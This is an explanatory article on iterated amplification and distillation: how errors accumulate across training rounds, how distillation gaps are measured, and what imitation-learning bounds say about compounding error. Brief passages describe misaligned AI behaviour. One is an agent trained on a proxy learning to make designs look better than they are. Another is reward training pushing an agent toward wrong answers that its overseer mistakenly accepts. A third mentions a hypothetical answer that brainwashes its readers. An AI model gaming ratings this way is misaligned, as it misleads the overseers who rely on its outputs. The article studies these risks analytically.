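# Error accumulation over rounds of amplification and distillation

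## How training alternates between amplification and distillation

Iterated amplification, often called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposed method for training an AI system on tasks that no person can do, or even judge, unaided. It alternates between two steps. In amplification, a human works on a question with the help of many copies of the current AI system, and the team should do better than a single copy would. In distillation, developers train a new AI system to produce the slow team's answers in one fast step. The new system then replaces the old one as the human's assistant, and the cycle starts again.

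Distillation never produces a perfect copy. Each new system supplies the assistants for the next cycle, so a mistake introduced in one distillation can end up in the training data for the next. These mistakes might accumulate over many cycles, level off, or disappear when a later cycle covers the same material. The mistakes can involve incompetence, where the system fails at what the human wants, or intentions, where the system comes to pursue something the human does not want. The evidence on these two differs a good deal, and the arithmetic below applies only to incompetence.

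### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano worked out the idea in a series of blog posts that began in 2016. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), first posted in January 2016, described the ideal that such training should approach. Ajeya Cotra wrote a short summary in 2018 that presented the scheme as a loop modeled on Go-playing programs. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) built a working version in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* and ran it on five small algorithmic problems. OpenAI's public announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), described the idea as being in its very early stages.

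Training a model requires some way to tell good answers from bad ones, and the method was motivated by tasks that lack one. The rules of Go determine who won, and people can label photographs, but neither approach works for designing a city's transit system. Developers could wait to see how the system performs, but Christiano and colleagues estimate that each new batch of data would then arrive with a delay of about ten years. Developers could instead train on a proxy such as user satisfaction, but the agent might then learn to make its designs look better than they are.

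Amplification builds the training signal out of smaller judgments. A person who cannot say which of two transit plans is better may still be able to say how construction cost, likely ridership and service to different neighbourhoods bear on the choice, provided that the AI system works out those factors.

### One round, step by step

H is the overseer, either a human or a procedure standing in for one. The overseer splits questions and combines the answers. A_n is the agent, the fast trained model, after n rounds. The amplified system, Amplify(H, A_n), is H together with several calls to A_n.

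Given a question, H first writes a subquestion whose answer would help. A copy of A_n answers it. H reads the answer, writes the next subquestion, and after a fixed number of these gives a final answer. Developers collect many pairs of question and final answer, throw the intermediate steps away, and train a new model to predict the final answer from the question alone. That model is A_(n+1). In short:

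A_(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A_n))

Training can start from an agent, A_0, that answers at random. The amplified system is then in effect H working alone, so the first trained agent learns to answer only the questions that H can answer without help. With that agent's help, H can answer slightly harder questions, which the next agent learns to answer, and so on. Amplification does not have to be efficient either. Christiano and colleagues require only that several copies of the agent under H's direction do somewhat better than one copy, since any improvement gives the next agent something to learn.

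One of their test problems makes a good running example because every step is visible. It uses a permutation, a rule that sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two items going to the same place. For example, 64 numbered boxes could each hold a slip with the number of a box, with each number appearing on exactly one slip. The problem is to find which box you reach after eight moves if you start at box 5 and each move takes you to the box named on the current box's slip.

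H can read individual slips but wants to avoid reading eight, so H asks the agent where four moves from box 5 lead. The agent answers 23. H then asks where four moves from box 23 lead, the agent answers 40, and H reports 40. If σ is the permutation and σ⁴ is four applications of it, H has used the identity σ⁸(x) = σ⁴(σ⁴(x)). For an odd number of moves, H also reads one slip.

In round one, H can do two or three moves by reading the slips alone, and A_1 learns to do the same. In round two, H uses A_1 to do four to seven moves, and A_2 learns from that. In round three, H uses A_2 to do eight to fifteen. After five rounds, the agent can handle anything up to 63 moves.

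The 2018 experiments ran amplification and distillation at the same time rather than in separate rounds, and the agent trained toward a target that improved as the agent did. A hand-written program stood in for the human. To call that program less often, the researchers trained a second model to imitate it, and the agent learned from answers this model produced with the help of copies of the agent. Dividing training into rounds is a simplification, but it makes it possible to track errors.

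### Why anyone distils, and why no answer key exists

H could skip distillation and keep splitting. An eight-move question becomes two four-move questions, then four two-move questions, then eight one-move questions, each answered by reading one slip. Each further level doubles the work. At a recursion depth of 30 (thirty successive splits before H reaches questions with direct answers), the tree has about a billion slips at the bottom, so splitting saves no work over following the trail box by box.

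Amplification takes even more work when the overseers are human. A forum commenter once asked Christiano what a ten-level tree of people could achieve if each person had one day to think and could ask the level below ten questions. Christiano guessed that it might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, though he added that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree would require about 1.1 billion days of human thought, or roughly three million years.

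Distillation avoids building the full tree of calls. In each round, H splits the task once and makes a few calls to the agent, which has already been trained to reproduce the results of the deeper levels. This saves an enormous amount of computation, but Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, point out that one pass through a model cannot in general reproduce an exponentially large tree of calls. For example, a small neural network cannot learn to multiply large integers in a single step, even from correct answers. Part of the loss in distillation may therefore come from training the agent on tasks it cannot do in one pass, and more careful training would not remove that part. They also note that this kind of loss need not be disastrous. The network in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by a similar loop,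 falls short of perfect play but still does very well against people.

AlphaZero's search, however, aimed at winning, which the rules of the game define from outside the training loop. In iterated amplification, the standard for a good answer exists only in the way H splits questions and combines the replies. Christiano and colleagues present this as the main novelty of their method, but it also makes errors hard to catch. If the team gives a wrong answer and H does not notice, that answer becomes the label for the next agent. Evans and colleagues expect training to be harder because the model learns from its own answers instead of true ones.

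### The two parts of a new agent's error

In the box example, suppose that A_2 errs on 1% of four-move questions and that H checks nothing. The amplified system needs two four-move answers to answer an eight-move question. If the errors are independent, both answers are right with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so the amplified system errs on 1.99% of eight-move questions. Independence hardly matters, because when starting boxes are drawn at random, the midpoints are spread just as evenly. Each four-move answer therefore has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2%.

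A correct second answer can't repair a wrong first one. A permutation never sends two different boxes to the same box, so four correct moves from a wrong box always end at a wrong box. The final answer is right only if the second call also makes an error, and that error exactly cancels the first.

Now developers train A_3 on these answers, and A_3 does not copy them perfectly. Say it departs from the amplified system on 0.5% of eight-move questions. Its error is then at most 1.99% + 0.5% = 2.49%, and this sum has two parts:

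- The *inherited error* is the part already present in the amplified system's outputs, here 1.99%.
- The *distillation gap*, written δ, is how often (or, for answers that come in degrees, by how much) the new agent departs from the amplified system that it learned from, here 0.5%.

In general, for questions with one right answer:

P(A_(n+1) is wrong) ≤ P(Amplify(H, A_n) is wrong) + δ

The sign is "at most" because when the new agent differs from the team, it may happen to correct one of the team's mistakes.

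Both parts of the error appeared in the 2018 permutation runs. The agent was always less accurate than the amplified system, and at each depth the amplified system was slightly less accurate than the agent was one depth below. The two parts need different remedies. A larger network or more training examples should shrink the gap between the agent and the amplified system, but neither corrects the error the agent inherits from that system, and a better copy may reproduce it more faithfully. Inherited error also includes any mistake on the overseer's side, such as a badly split question, a careless combination of good answers, or a slip by the model that imitates the overseer.

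### Close to what?

An agent's accuracy depends on which of three standards it is compared with. The nearest is the amplified system it has just imitated. The second is the true answer, where there is one. The third is Christiano's 2016 ideal, HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), in which a human answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that same human would with access to the same machine. Expanded, this definition gives an unlimited tree of overseers in which every helper is a fresh copy of the overseer and there is no distillation.

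An agent can be very close to the first standard and far from the other two. Suppose that in a late round the amplified system is wrong on 40% of its questions. A new agent with a gap of 0.5% agrees with this training target 99.5% of the time, so its training curves look excellent, but it is also wrong about 40% of the time. The ideal tree would make no mistakes on these questions, because H reads slips correctly at every level of the tree, so the agent also disagrees with the tree about 40% of the time.

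The ideal tree can also give wrong answers. Suppose H forgets the extra move for odd numbers and answers nine-move questions as if they asked for eight. The tree then gets nearly every nine-move question wrong, except for boxes whose slips bear their own numbers. An agent that reproduces this tree perfectly has no distillation gap and has lost nothing over the rounds, but it repeats the tree's wrong answers, which come from H's mistake rather than from distillation.

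For the questions that motivated the method, the second standard is often out of reach. Which transit plan is better depends partly on facts and partly on how to weigh costs against benefits, and no key lists the answer. Hence the appeal of the tree as a target. Christiano wrote that HCH was the best way he had to specify a human's enlightened judgment precisely, while granting that it had plenty of problems. One of them came up in the discussion under his post. If questions can lead back to themselves, the definition no longer picks out one set of answers, and among the consistent sets there could be a bad one: a commenter imagined an answer that brainwashes each human who reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that bad solutions could exist and said that it would take work to rule them out. (The boxes are safe from this, because every split halves the number of moves.)

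Another reason to distinguish the tree from the agent is that no round trains on the tree. A_(n+1) imitates H with A_n, which imitated H with A_(n-1), and so on back to the start. paulfchristiano distinguished this stepwise predictor from one that predicts the full tree's output directly, and expected the stepwise one to be less accurate but easier to build. The accumulated error is how far the stepwise predictor's output strays from the full tree's.

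Developers can always measure the first of the three distances by running the amplified system on fresh questions and comparing the answers. In the 2018 experiments, they could also measure the second, because a computer can follow slips. In the intended uses, they would be able to measure only the first.

### Three ways the rounds can go

In the unchecked version of the box problem, inherited error roughly doubles each time the number of moves doubles, and each distillation adds some error of its own. If the error is 1% at four moves and each distillation adds 0.5%, the error is at most about 2.5% at eight moves and 5.5% at sixteen.

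Suppose instead that H can catch some mistakes, say by asking several copies of the agent the same question and discarding answers that disagree, so that only half of the agent's error reaches the amplified system. Each round then halves the existing error and adds another 0.5%. The total settles at 1%, where the halving removes as much error as the round adds.

The third possibility is that a later round corrects a particular mistake. Suppose A_3 gets one eight-move question wrong only because it copied imperfectly, while its four-move answers along that trail are right. In the next round, H answers the eight-move question again by combining two four-move answers and reaches the correct box, so A_4 trains on the correct label. Later rounds don't correct H's habit of treating nine moves as eight, because H repeats it in each round.

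## What is lost in a single distillation

The box example put the distillation gap, the difference between a new agent and the team it learned from, at 0.5%. One number is enough to describe this gap when the agent and the team are each consistent, so that asking either one the same question again gets the same answer as before. The gap is then the *disagreement rate*, the share of questions on which the agent's answer differs from the team's.

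Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and then counting disagreements misleads. Suppose two transit plans are equally good and the amplified system recommends each half the time. An agent that has learned this perfectly also recommends each half the time, yet if you ask both once, they disagree on half of the occasions. It makes more sense to compare probabilities. Write T(y) for the probability that the amplified system gives answer y to a question, and S(y) for the new agent's probability. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the differences over all possible answers:

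TV = ½ Σ |T(y) − S(y)|

The total variation (TV) distance is zero for the perfect copy. It is also the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event, including the event that the answer is wrong. The average TV distance can therefore serve as δ in the earlier bound on the new agent's error.

Training usually minimises something else, the *KL divergence*:

KL = Σ T(y) ln(T(y) / S(y))

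KL heavily penalises an agent for treating an answer as nearly impossible when the amplified system sometimes gives it. Suppose the amplified system approves a certain design 99.9% of the time and raises a warning the other 0.1%. One agent warns 0.2% of the time, and another warns once in a billion times. Both have a TV of about 0.1%, but the KL is about forty times larger for the agent that almost never warns (0.0128 against 0.0003), so KL is the better measure if the warning matters.

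TV is never more than √(KL/2), so a small KL does guarantee a small TV, but the KL has to be very small for the guarantee to be useful. To be sure of a TV below 0.5% with this bound, developers need a KL below 0.00005. Researchers also tend to report KL per token (a word or a piece of one), and these amounts add up over a whole answer. At 0.01 per token, a 200-token answer has a KL of 2, and the bound on TV is then 1, which is the highest value TV can have.

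### How an average hides a certain failure

Suppose developers test an agent on a mix of questions in which one in a thousand asks for 63 moves. The agent gets every 63-move question wrong and everything else right, so its average gap is 0.1% and its worst-case gap is 100%. Another agent might have a 0.1% chance of error each time it answers any question. The two agents look the same on a random test. A test of 1,000 questions has a 37% chance of containing no 63-move questions, and developers need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of including at least one.

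Asking again will almost always give the right answer if the agent's errors are scattered at random, but it never helps if the agent fails on every 63-move question. H also doesn't pick subquestions at random. To answer a 126-move question, H asks two 63-move questions, so an amplified system built on the second agent will get nearly all 126-move questions wrong. If the share of 63-move questions rose from one in a thousand during training to one in ten during use, that agent's average gap would rise from 0.1% to 10% without any change in the agent.

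Christiano and colleagues noted that the mix of training questions determines how training allocates a model's capacity, and that this mix has to include subquestions as well as the questions people care about. For the permutation problem, they divided the possible numbers of moves into five ranges, chose a range with equal probability, and then chose a number within it. Each number from 32 to 63 came up once in 160 questions on average. An agent that got every 63-move question wrong and all the others right would still have matched its training target more than 99% of the time.

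Some evidence suggests that real gaps are uneven in this way. Much of it comes from ordinary distillation, where a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model outside any loop. The teacher corresponds to the amplified system and the student to the new agent. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) cites 2022 work by Lukasik and colleagues in which the gains from distillation were uneven and students sometimes magnified the teacher's small errors. It also cites a 2021 study by Stanton and colleagues, which found that distillation often improves a student's performance on new data without making it match the teacher's probabilities closely.

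### Where the gap comes from

An agent may have seen too few examples. More data removes this part of the gap, and an amplified system can keep producing data as long as someone pays for the computation. In the 2018 experiments, learning the tasks from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls per task to the program that stood in for the human, because a model trained to imitate the program took its place for the rest. Generating the training answers this way roughly doubled the computation. Rare questions are harder to cover. Random sampling produces only one 63-move example per thousand, so developers would have to add more deliberately, which requires knowing which rare questions matter.

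Training can also stop before the agent has learned all it could from its examples. More compute usually fixes this, although a network can settle into a poor solution that longer training does not improve. Working in rounds creates some pressure to stop early, because there is already another target to train on. Christiano and colleagues, for example, moved the agent on to larger problems as soon as it matched 85% of its training answers, not counting questions on which the procedure had returned "?".

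Neither remedy helps an agent that is too small. Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. In simplified form:

student's loss = teacher's loss + k × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters in the student and D is the amount of text it learns from. The factor k depends on the teacher's loss and on how well the student would have learned without a teacher. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their runs. With unlimited data, the term B/D^β disappears but A/N^α remains, and only a larger student can reduce it. The formula fits their results to within about 1%. Its loss compares the student with real text rather than with the teacher, so it doesn't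 measure δ. Some students differed from their teachers and had a lower loss as a result.

Even a very large network can fail if the answer takes more successive steps than its layers can perform. The network then needs more layers, or the agent needs permission to write down intermediate steps, which gives up some of the speed distillation was meant to provide. More examples or wider layers don't help. The boxes are a favourable case because the calculation can be shortened. You can work out where two moves lead from every box, then four, and reach 32 after five doublings. A 63-move question then takes at most six look-ups. The network has a chance of learning this short calculation in place of the long trail, but designing a transit system may have no such shortcut.

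### Tasks that did and did not distil

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tried one round of something close to amplification and distillation on Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 language model. They had the model answer questions by slow procedures, such as rephrasing the question before answering it. On tasks with short answers, they ran the procedure several times and kept the examples on which the runs were consistent enough. Then they trained the same model to give the final answer without the intermediate steps. The student had as many parameters as the teacher, so any loss can't be due to a difference in size.

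| Task | Direct answer | Slow procedure | Distilled model | Least possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of several words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 53.5% |
| Track a coin through a series of flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 1.5% |
| Trivia, with a misleading opinion in the question | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 5.3% |

The last column follows from the accuracies. If one system is right on 44.5% of questions and the other on 98%, they must give different answers to at least 53.5% of them. The last-letter task therefore has a very large distillation gap, measured against a single run of the slow procedure, and this gap makes the agent far more accurate. On the coin task, the two accuracies are almost equal, but the errors might fall on different questions. The answers there are yes or no, so the disagreement rate could be anything from 1.5% to 47%, and developers can't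 measure the gap by comparing accuracies alone.

The distilled model's 98% score depended partly on the consistency filter, without which it scored 87.5%. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered the same way, its score rose from 30% to 69.5%, so a good part of the improvement had little to do with the slow procedure.

The method also worked for a procedure that splits the job of judging a text into parts, solves each part and merges the results, which is the closest of the four to what H does. The method failed for complex mathematics that the model had to reason through in writing. According to The Decoder's *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models fails*, the researchers suspected that some tasks are too complex to answer directly. That fits the limit on successive steps, but a single failed run could also have come from too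 little data or training. Yu and colleagues also mention a method by Deng and colleagues that removes the written steps gradually during training. It did much better than removing them all at once but still did worse than writing them out.

More recent methods train models to carry out the steps as internal vectors instead of words. On grade-school mathematics, this can match written reasoning with a small fraction of the computation, but the model still needs more than one pass to complete the steps.

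### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

A better amplified system produces a better agent, but only up to a point. Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher while holding the student fixed made the student better at first, then stopped helping, and eventually made the student worse. Researchers call this the *capacity gap*. The KL divergence between student and teacher rose with the teacher's ability in every case, so the student copied better teachers less faithfully. A teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss.

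Busbridge and colleagues prove, in a simple mathematical model, that a better teacher can make a student worse. A small example shows how. Suppose the truth has two independent parts, of size 3 and 4, and no model can have a total length (by Pythagoras) above 3. A weak teacher that represents only the part of size 3 gets it exactly right and misses the other, for an error of 4. A stronger teacher represents both parts but has to shrink them to 1.8 and 2.4 to fit the limit, for an error of 2. A student that can represent only the part of size 3 learns 3 from the weak teacher, for an error of 4, but only 1.8 from the stronger one, for an error of √(1.2² + 4²), about 4.18. The student does worse because the stronger teacher shrinks the part the student can learn to make room for the part it can't.

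The researchers found the same pattern with small networks on an artificial puzzle, but only when the puzzle mixed cases that were easy for the student with harder ones. Amplification tends to produce this mix, since each round adds harder questions to the ones the agent can already answer.

If the amplified system improves every round and the agent's size stays fixed, these results suggest that the gap between them will widen and each round will add less. Eventually, making the amplified system stronger would make the agent it trains weaker. Iterated amplification has the advantage of moving in small steps. Busbridge and colleagues cite 2020 work by Mirzadeh and colleagues that used intermediate models to help a student learn from a much stronger teacher. Small steps make the target easier to approach, but they don't enlarge what the agent can represent, so the student in the example can't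 learn the part of size 4 by any route.

The obvious remedy is to enlarge the agent over successive rounds. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) propose in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* that the best student is about 0.4 times the size of its teacher. This rule is hard to apply here because an amplified system consists of several calls to an agent that may be the same size as the student. A version of the rule based on loss carries over more easily, since Busbridge and colleagues treat the size rule as a special case of it.

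There are other reasons to be cautious about applying Busbridge and colleagues' result to iterated amplification. Their students were trained on the teacher's full probabilities for every next token, whereas the agent in iterated amplification may be trained only on finished answers, and the researchers say they can't be sure their findings hold in that setting. Each of their experiments also involved a single distillation rather than a chain. They found that, with enough data, training ordinary language models on real text works at least as well as distillation, but that alternative isn't available for questions without an answer key.

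### Learning from a reward instead of a copy

The amplified system can also grade the agent's answers instead of supplying answers for the agent to imitate. Developers then learn a reward function from the amplified system and train the agent to score well on it. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in 2018 but suspected that many important applications would need the reward-based approach.

In the earlier example of two equally good transit plans, an agent that always recommends the same plan has a total variation of 0.5 from the amplified system and an infinite KL divergence, but it loses no reward. This could help a small agent a lot, because it can look for any good answer within its reach and ignore how the amplified system would have phrased it. The sensible measure of the gap here is the shortfall in reward, which is how much lower the amplified system rates the agent's answers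 than its own.

A shortfall of zero means little when the ratings are wrong. Suppose that on some hard question the agent finds the right answer once in 10,000 attempts, and once in 1,000 attempts it produces a wrong answer that the amplified system mistakenly accepts. Training rewards both, so ten out of every eleven rewarded answers are wrong, and the agent mostly learns to make the mistake. An agent trained by imitation would be wrong about as often as the amplified system, give or take the gap. Training on a reward, however, can push the agent toward answers that the system mistakenly rates highly.

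A reward also gives the agent less information at the start. If every attempt scores zero, the agent has nothing to learn from, whereas even one example to imitate contains a complete answer. Developers could start with imitation and switch to a reward later, but this only postpones the problem of mistaken ratings. More data doesn't fix that problem, because more attempts give the agent more chances to find an answer that the amplified system wrongly accepts.

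### Deep Cogito's models

Deep Cogito, a San Francisco company, says it trains its language models by iterated distillation and amplification. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, built on existing open models. The company lists written reasoning, checking answers and sampling several responses among its amplification techniques, and it then trains the model to internalise the results. It describes no human who splits up questions, so the overseer in this version seems to be a fixed procedure.

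Deep Cogito's remarks on distillation are consistent with the trouble Yu and colleagues had with mathematics. The company kept the reasoning short partly because short chains are easier to distil. A footnote in *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) adds that distilling without the chains of thought is "not useful", and that the company therefore didn't use regular distillation. It doesn't describe the approach used instead. The company also trained its largest model, with 671 billion parameters, on a signal about the reasoning itself, and reported chains 60% shorter than those of a comparable DeepSeek model. *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025) again credits supervision of the reasoning process for the short chains.

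None of these announcements gives the number of rounds or a distillation gap for any round. They compare finished models with competitors on standard benchmarks. The European Open Source AI Index, a catalogue of how openly developers release their models, found no training code or peer-reviewed paper for v2.1. Measuring δ would require the amplified system from the round before. The public weights let anyone compare a finished model's direct answers with those it gives after reasoning, but that reasoning already uses the new agent.

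## Compounding error within one run: what imitation learning shows

The distillation gap is measured over whole answers, but agents usually produce an answer through many small decisions. A language model chooses one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A driving program steers, detects the car's new position, and steers again. An early mistake in a run can make later decisions worse, even though the agent hasn't changed.

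Imitation learning is the study of how to train a *learner* to behave like an *expert*. Distillation by copying is one case of it, with the amplified system as the expert and the new agent as the learner. Researchers have worked out how bad the damage from compounding error can get within one run. The horizon, T, is the number of successive decisions in the run.

### How one mistake can cost most of a run

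The simplest method is *behaviour cloning*. Developers record the situations the expert encounters and what the expert does in each, then train the learner to predict the expert's choice. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the upper bound on how far the learner falls short of the expert grows with the square of the horizon, so a run twice as long can have four times the shortfall.

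To derive this, let each decision incur a loss between 0 and 1, and let ε be the learner's chance of choosing differently from the expert in a situation the expert would reach.

1. Before its first departure, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done. It is still on familiar ground, so its chance of departing at the next decision is ε.
2. The first departure comes at decision t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), which is at most ε.
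3. The learner may then be in a situation that the training data never covered. In the worst case, this decision and all later ones cost 1 each, or T − t + 1 in total.
4. Summing over t, the expected loss is at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this bound is 5.05 and the exact sum is 4.89. The learner departs from the expert in about 9.5% of runs and loses an average of 51 decisions in those runs. If each mistake affected only the decision where it occurred, the expected loss would be 0.1. Doubling the horizon to 200 raises the expected loss to 18.8, almost four times as much.

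The result is usually stated as εT², which is 10 in this example. This figure is larger because ε is an average over the run, and the errors may all fall at the start. A learner that errs 10% of the time on its first decision and never afterwards also has an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 decisions. It loses all 100 decisions in a tenth of its runs, so its expected loss is 10.

Missing training data is one cause of such losses. If a car leaves the road, a learner trained only on road driving may keep steering badly because it has never seen grass. But a learner can lose just as much from a single mistake. In the box problem, an agent that misreads the first slip stays on the wrong trail even if it reads every later slip correctly, so more data on later moves would not help.

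### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a way to collect the missing data. Their method, DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), starts with behaviour cloning. The learner then takes control, and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. Developers add these labels to all the earlier data, train a new learner on the combined data, and repeat the process.

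DAgger's guarantee depends on u, the most that a single mistake can add to a run's total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The bound comes from starting with a run that the expert controls entirely, then giving the learner the first decision, then the first two, and so on. Each step changes the outcome only if the learner and the expert disagree at the newly transferred decision. They disagree with probability ε on average, now measured in the situations the learner reaches, and each disagreement adds at most u to the loss. After T steps the learner controls the whole run, so the total extra loss is at most uTε.

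A kart that drifts toward the edge of a track may need three decisions to get back, so u is 3 and the bound for ε = 0.001 and T = 100 is 0.3. But even the expert can't recover after a misread slip, so u can be as large as 100 and the bound is 10, the same as for behaviour cloning. DAgger removes the quadratic growth only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes in a few decisions.

The two values of ε may also differ. A DAgger learner has to handle both the expert's situations and its own, and a small model may fit this wider range less well. The guarantee applies to the best learner from a series of training rounds, and the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT. The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which is generally not true for neural networks.

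In the Super Tux Kart experiment, a person steered a kart around a track floating in space. Training the learner on more of these laps didn't make it fall off less often, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of about 1,000 examples each, and never fell after fifteen rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned learner often got stuck when it ended up against one. DAgger learners encountered this situation during training and learned to get free.

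DAgger helped less when later inputs depended only slightly on earlier choices. Ross and colleagues trained a program to read handwritten words letter by letter, with its guess at the previous letter as part of the input. DAgger raised its accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. Most of the input was the image of the current letter, which didn't change when the program misread the previous letter.

### When the expert's answers don't help

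Ross and Bagnell's result left open whether a better method could avoid the quadratic loss. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, proved that without further assumptions no method can avoid it in the worst case, even if the learner can consult the expert throughout training. With S possible situations and M training runs of T steps each, every method loses at least on the order of ST²/M on some task.

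For 10 situations, 100 decisions and 10,000 runs, the formula gives 10 lost decisions, up to a constant factor. If the horizon doubles, developers need four times as many runs to keep the loss the same. Behaviour cloning achieves this rate when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, so DAgger can't improve on it in the worst case.

The proof relies on situations that the learner never met in training, where it has to guess because it knows neither what the expert would do nor where any action leads. It uses a task in which a wrong guess sends the learner somewhere it can't recover from. This doesn't contradict DAgger's guarantee, because u is about as large as T in this task. The setting is also *tabular*, meaning that the learner can't apply what it learned in one situation to another. A neural network that generalises well may do much better.

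A learner that knows where its actions lead can recover from mistakes. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a driver who has gone off the road and can plan a way back. The paper shows that with this knowledge the loss grows as T^(3/2) instead of T², and that no method can do better in general when there are three or more possible situations. In the numerical example, the loss falls from 10 to about 1.

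Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, warn that the assumption that mistakes are easy to recover from often fails where a single wrong action does great harm. In their method, the expert takes control only when the learner's action would add more than a threshold p to the loss. The total loss is at most pT + qεT², where q is the share of situations in which the expert steps in. If p = 0.001 and q = 2%, this bound is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 in the running example, against 10 for behaviour cloning. The benefit depends on serious mistakes being rare and on being able to estimate the loss an action will cause, which is difficult for an overseer who can't judge the final answer.

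### When a longer run costs nothing extra

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, cite a more encouraging result from 2024 by Foster, Block and Misra. In some settings, training on the *log loss* eliminates the extra error from a long horizon. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the expert's choice. Language models ordinarily train on this loss, and minimising it is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the expert to the learner.

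For example, suppose that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and that the learner has a million candidate rules, one of which is the expert's. A candidate that gives zero probability to something the expert did has infinite log loss, so a single contradiction eliminates it. A candidate that differs from the expert at least once in a fraction p of runs survives M recorded runs with probability (1 − p)^M. With 10,000 recorded runs, there is a 99% chance that every surviving candidate differs from the expert in fewer than 0.2% of runs.

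The horizon T doesn't appear in this calculation. A longer run gives a bad candidate more chances to go wrong, but also gives developers more chances to catch it. The expected loss is at most 0.2% of the most that one run can lose. This bound is the same for any horizon if each run either succeeds or fails, but grows in proportion to T if every decision can add its own loss.

The case also requires the learner to use one rule throughout the run. If it could use a separate rule for each decision, the number of candidates would rise from C to C^T. The logarithm of that number, which determines how much data is needed, would be T times larger. If each decision also had a separate cost, the loss would again grow with T². Rajaraman and colleagues allowed both in their 2020 worst case, so the two results are compatible.

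If a model departs from its teacher on a fixed share of tokens, such as 0.1%, longer answers still go wrong more often. The 2024 result instead concerns how much error remains after training on a given number of runs, and longer runs contain more training examples.

### Actions that vary continuously

A learner that chooses among a few tokens can match the expert exactly, but one that sets a steering angle will nearly always be slightly off. An initial error of 0.001 grows to about 13.8 after 100 decisions if the learner's later steering enlarges the deviation by 10% at each decision, and practically disappears if the steering shrinks it by 10% each time.

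Simchowitz and colleagues proved that this exponential growth can occur even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. Their proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. The expert's policy for one system makes the other unstable, and the recorded runs don't contain enough information to tell the two systems apart. A learner that imitates well on the recorded data therefore risks destabilising the system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would fail to imitate either expert.

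This result assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system works and can't experiment or question the expert. It also assumes that the expert and the system behave smoothly and without randomness, and that the learner responds smoothly, with any random noise independent of the situation. Learners that commit to several actions at once, or whose randomness varies with the situation, can avoid the problem in the paper's example. Simple cloning can also avoid it if the expert's runs cover a wide enough range of situations. In unstable systems, no method that only watches the expert can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

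Most language models choose discrete tokens, so the milder results are the relevant ones for them. Models that reason through internal vectors pass continuous values from step to step, but the proof depends on the system being unknown, and their developers know exactly how the network computes each value.

Imitation also fails over long runs for reasons other than compounding. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, studied why robots often perform better when they carry out a sequence of actions without checking their cameras in between. The usual explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. The researchers trained robot policies that saw only the last two camera frames and compared experts who acted on the current scene alone with experts who also relied on memory.

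When the expert used no memory, the robots generally did best by checking after every action. On a simulated furniture-assembly task, measures to reduce compounding, including a form of DAgger, affected the best sequence length much less than removing the expert's memory did. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which long sequences helped even with a memoryless expert, and they suggest that too little training data or an expert with a success rate of about 70% could explain the difference. Before developers blame compounding for a distilled agent's failures, they should therefore check whether the teacher used information that the agent doesn't receive.

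### Why the T² law doesn't apply to rounds

The derivation doesn't support replacing T with the number of rounds and concluding that ten rounds of amplification and distillation multiply the error by a hundred. One factor of T counts the chances to depart from the expert, and the other counts the decisions at stake after a departure. The second factor doesn't carry over to rounds, because developers use only the final agent, and an earlier agent's mistake matters only if it affects the final agent's answers.

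Each round also passes on a new agent, which the next amplified system uses to start again from the original question. Within a run, the learner instead has to continue from whatever situation its mistake created, such as the wrong box. The imitation bounds also compare the learner with a fixed expert, whereas the amplified system relies on the previous agent for its subanswers. How much of that agent's error reaches the amplified system's answer depends on how H uses those subanswers, and εT² has no term for how H uses them.

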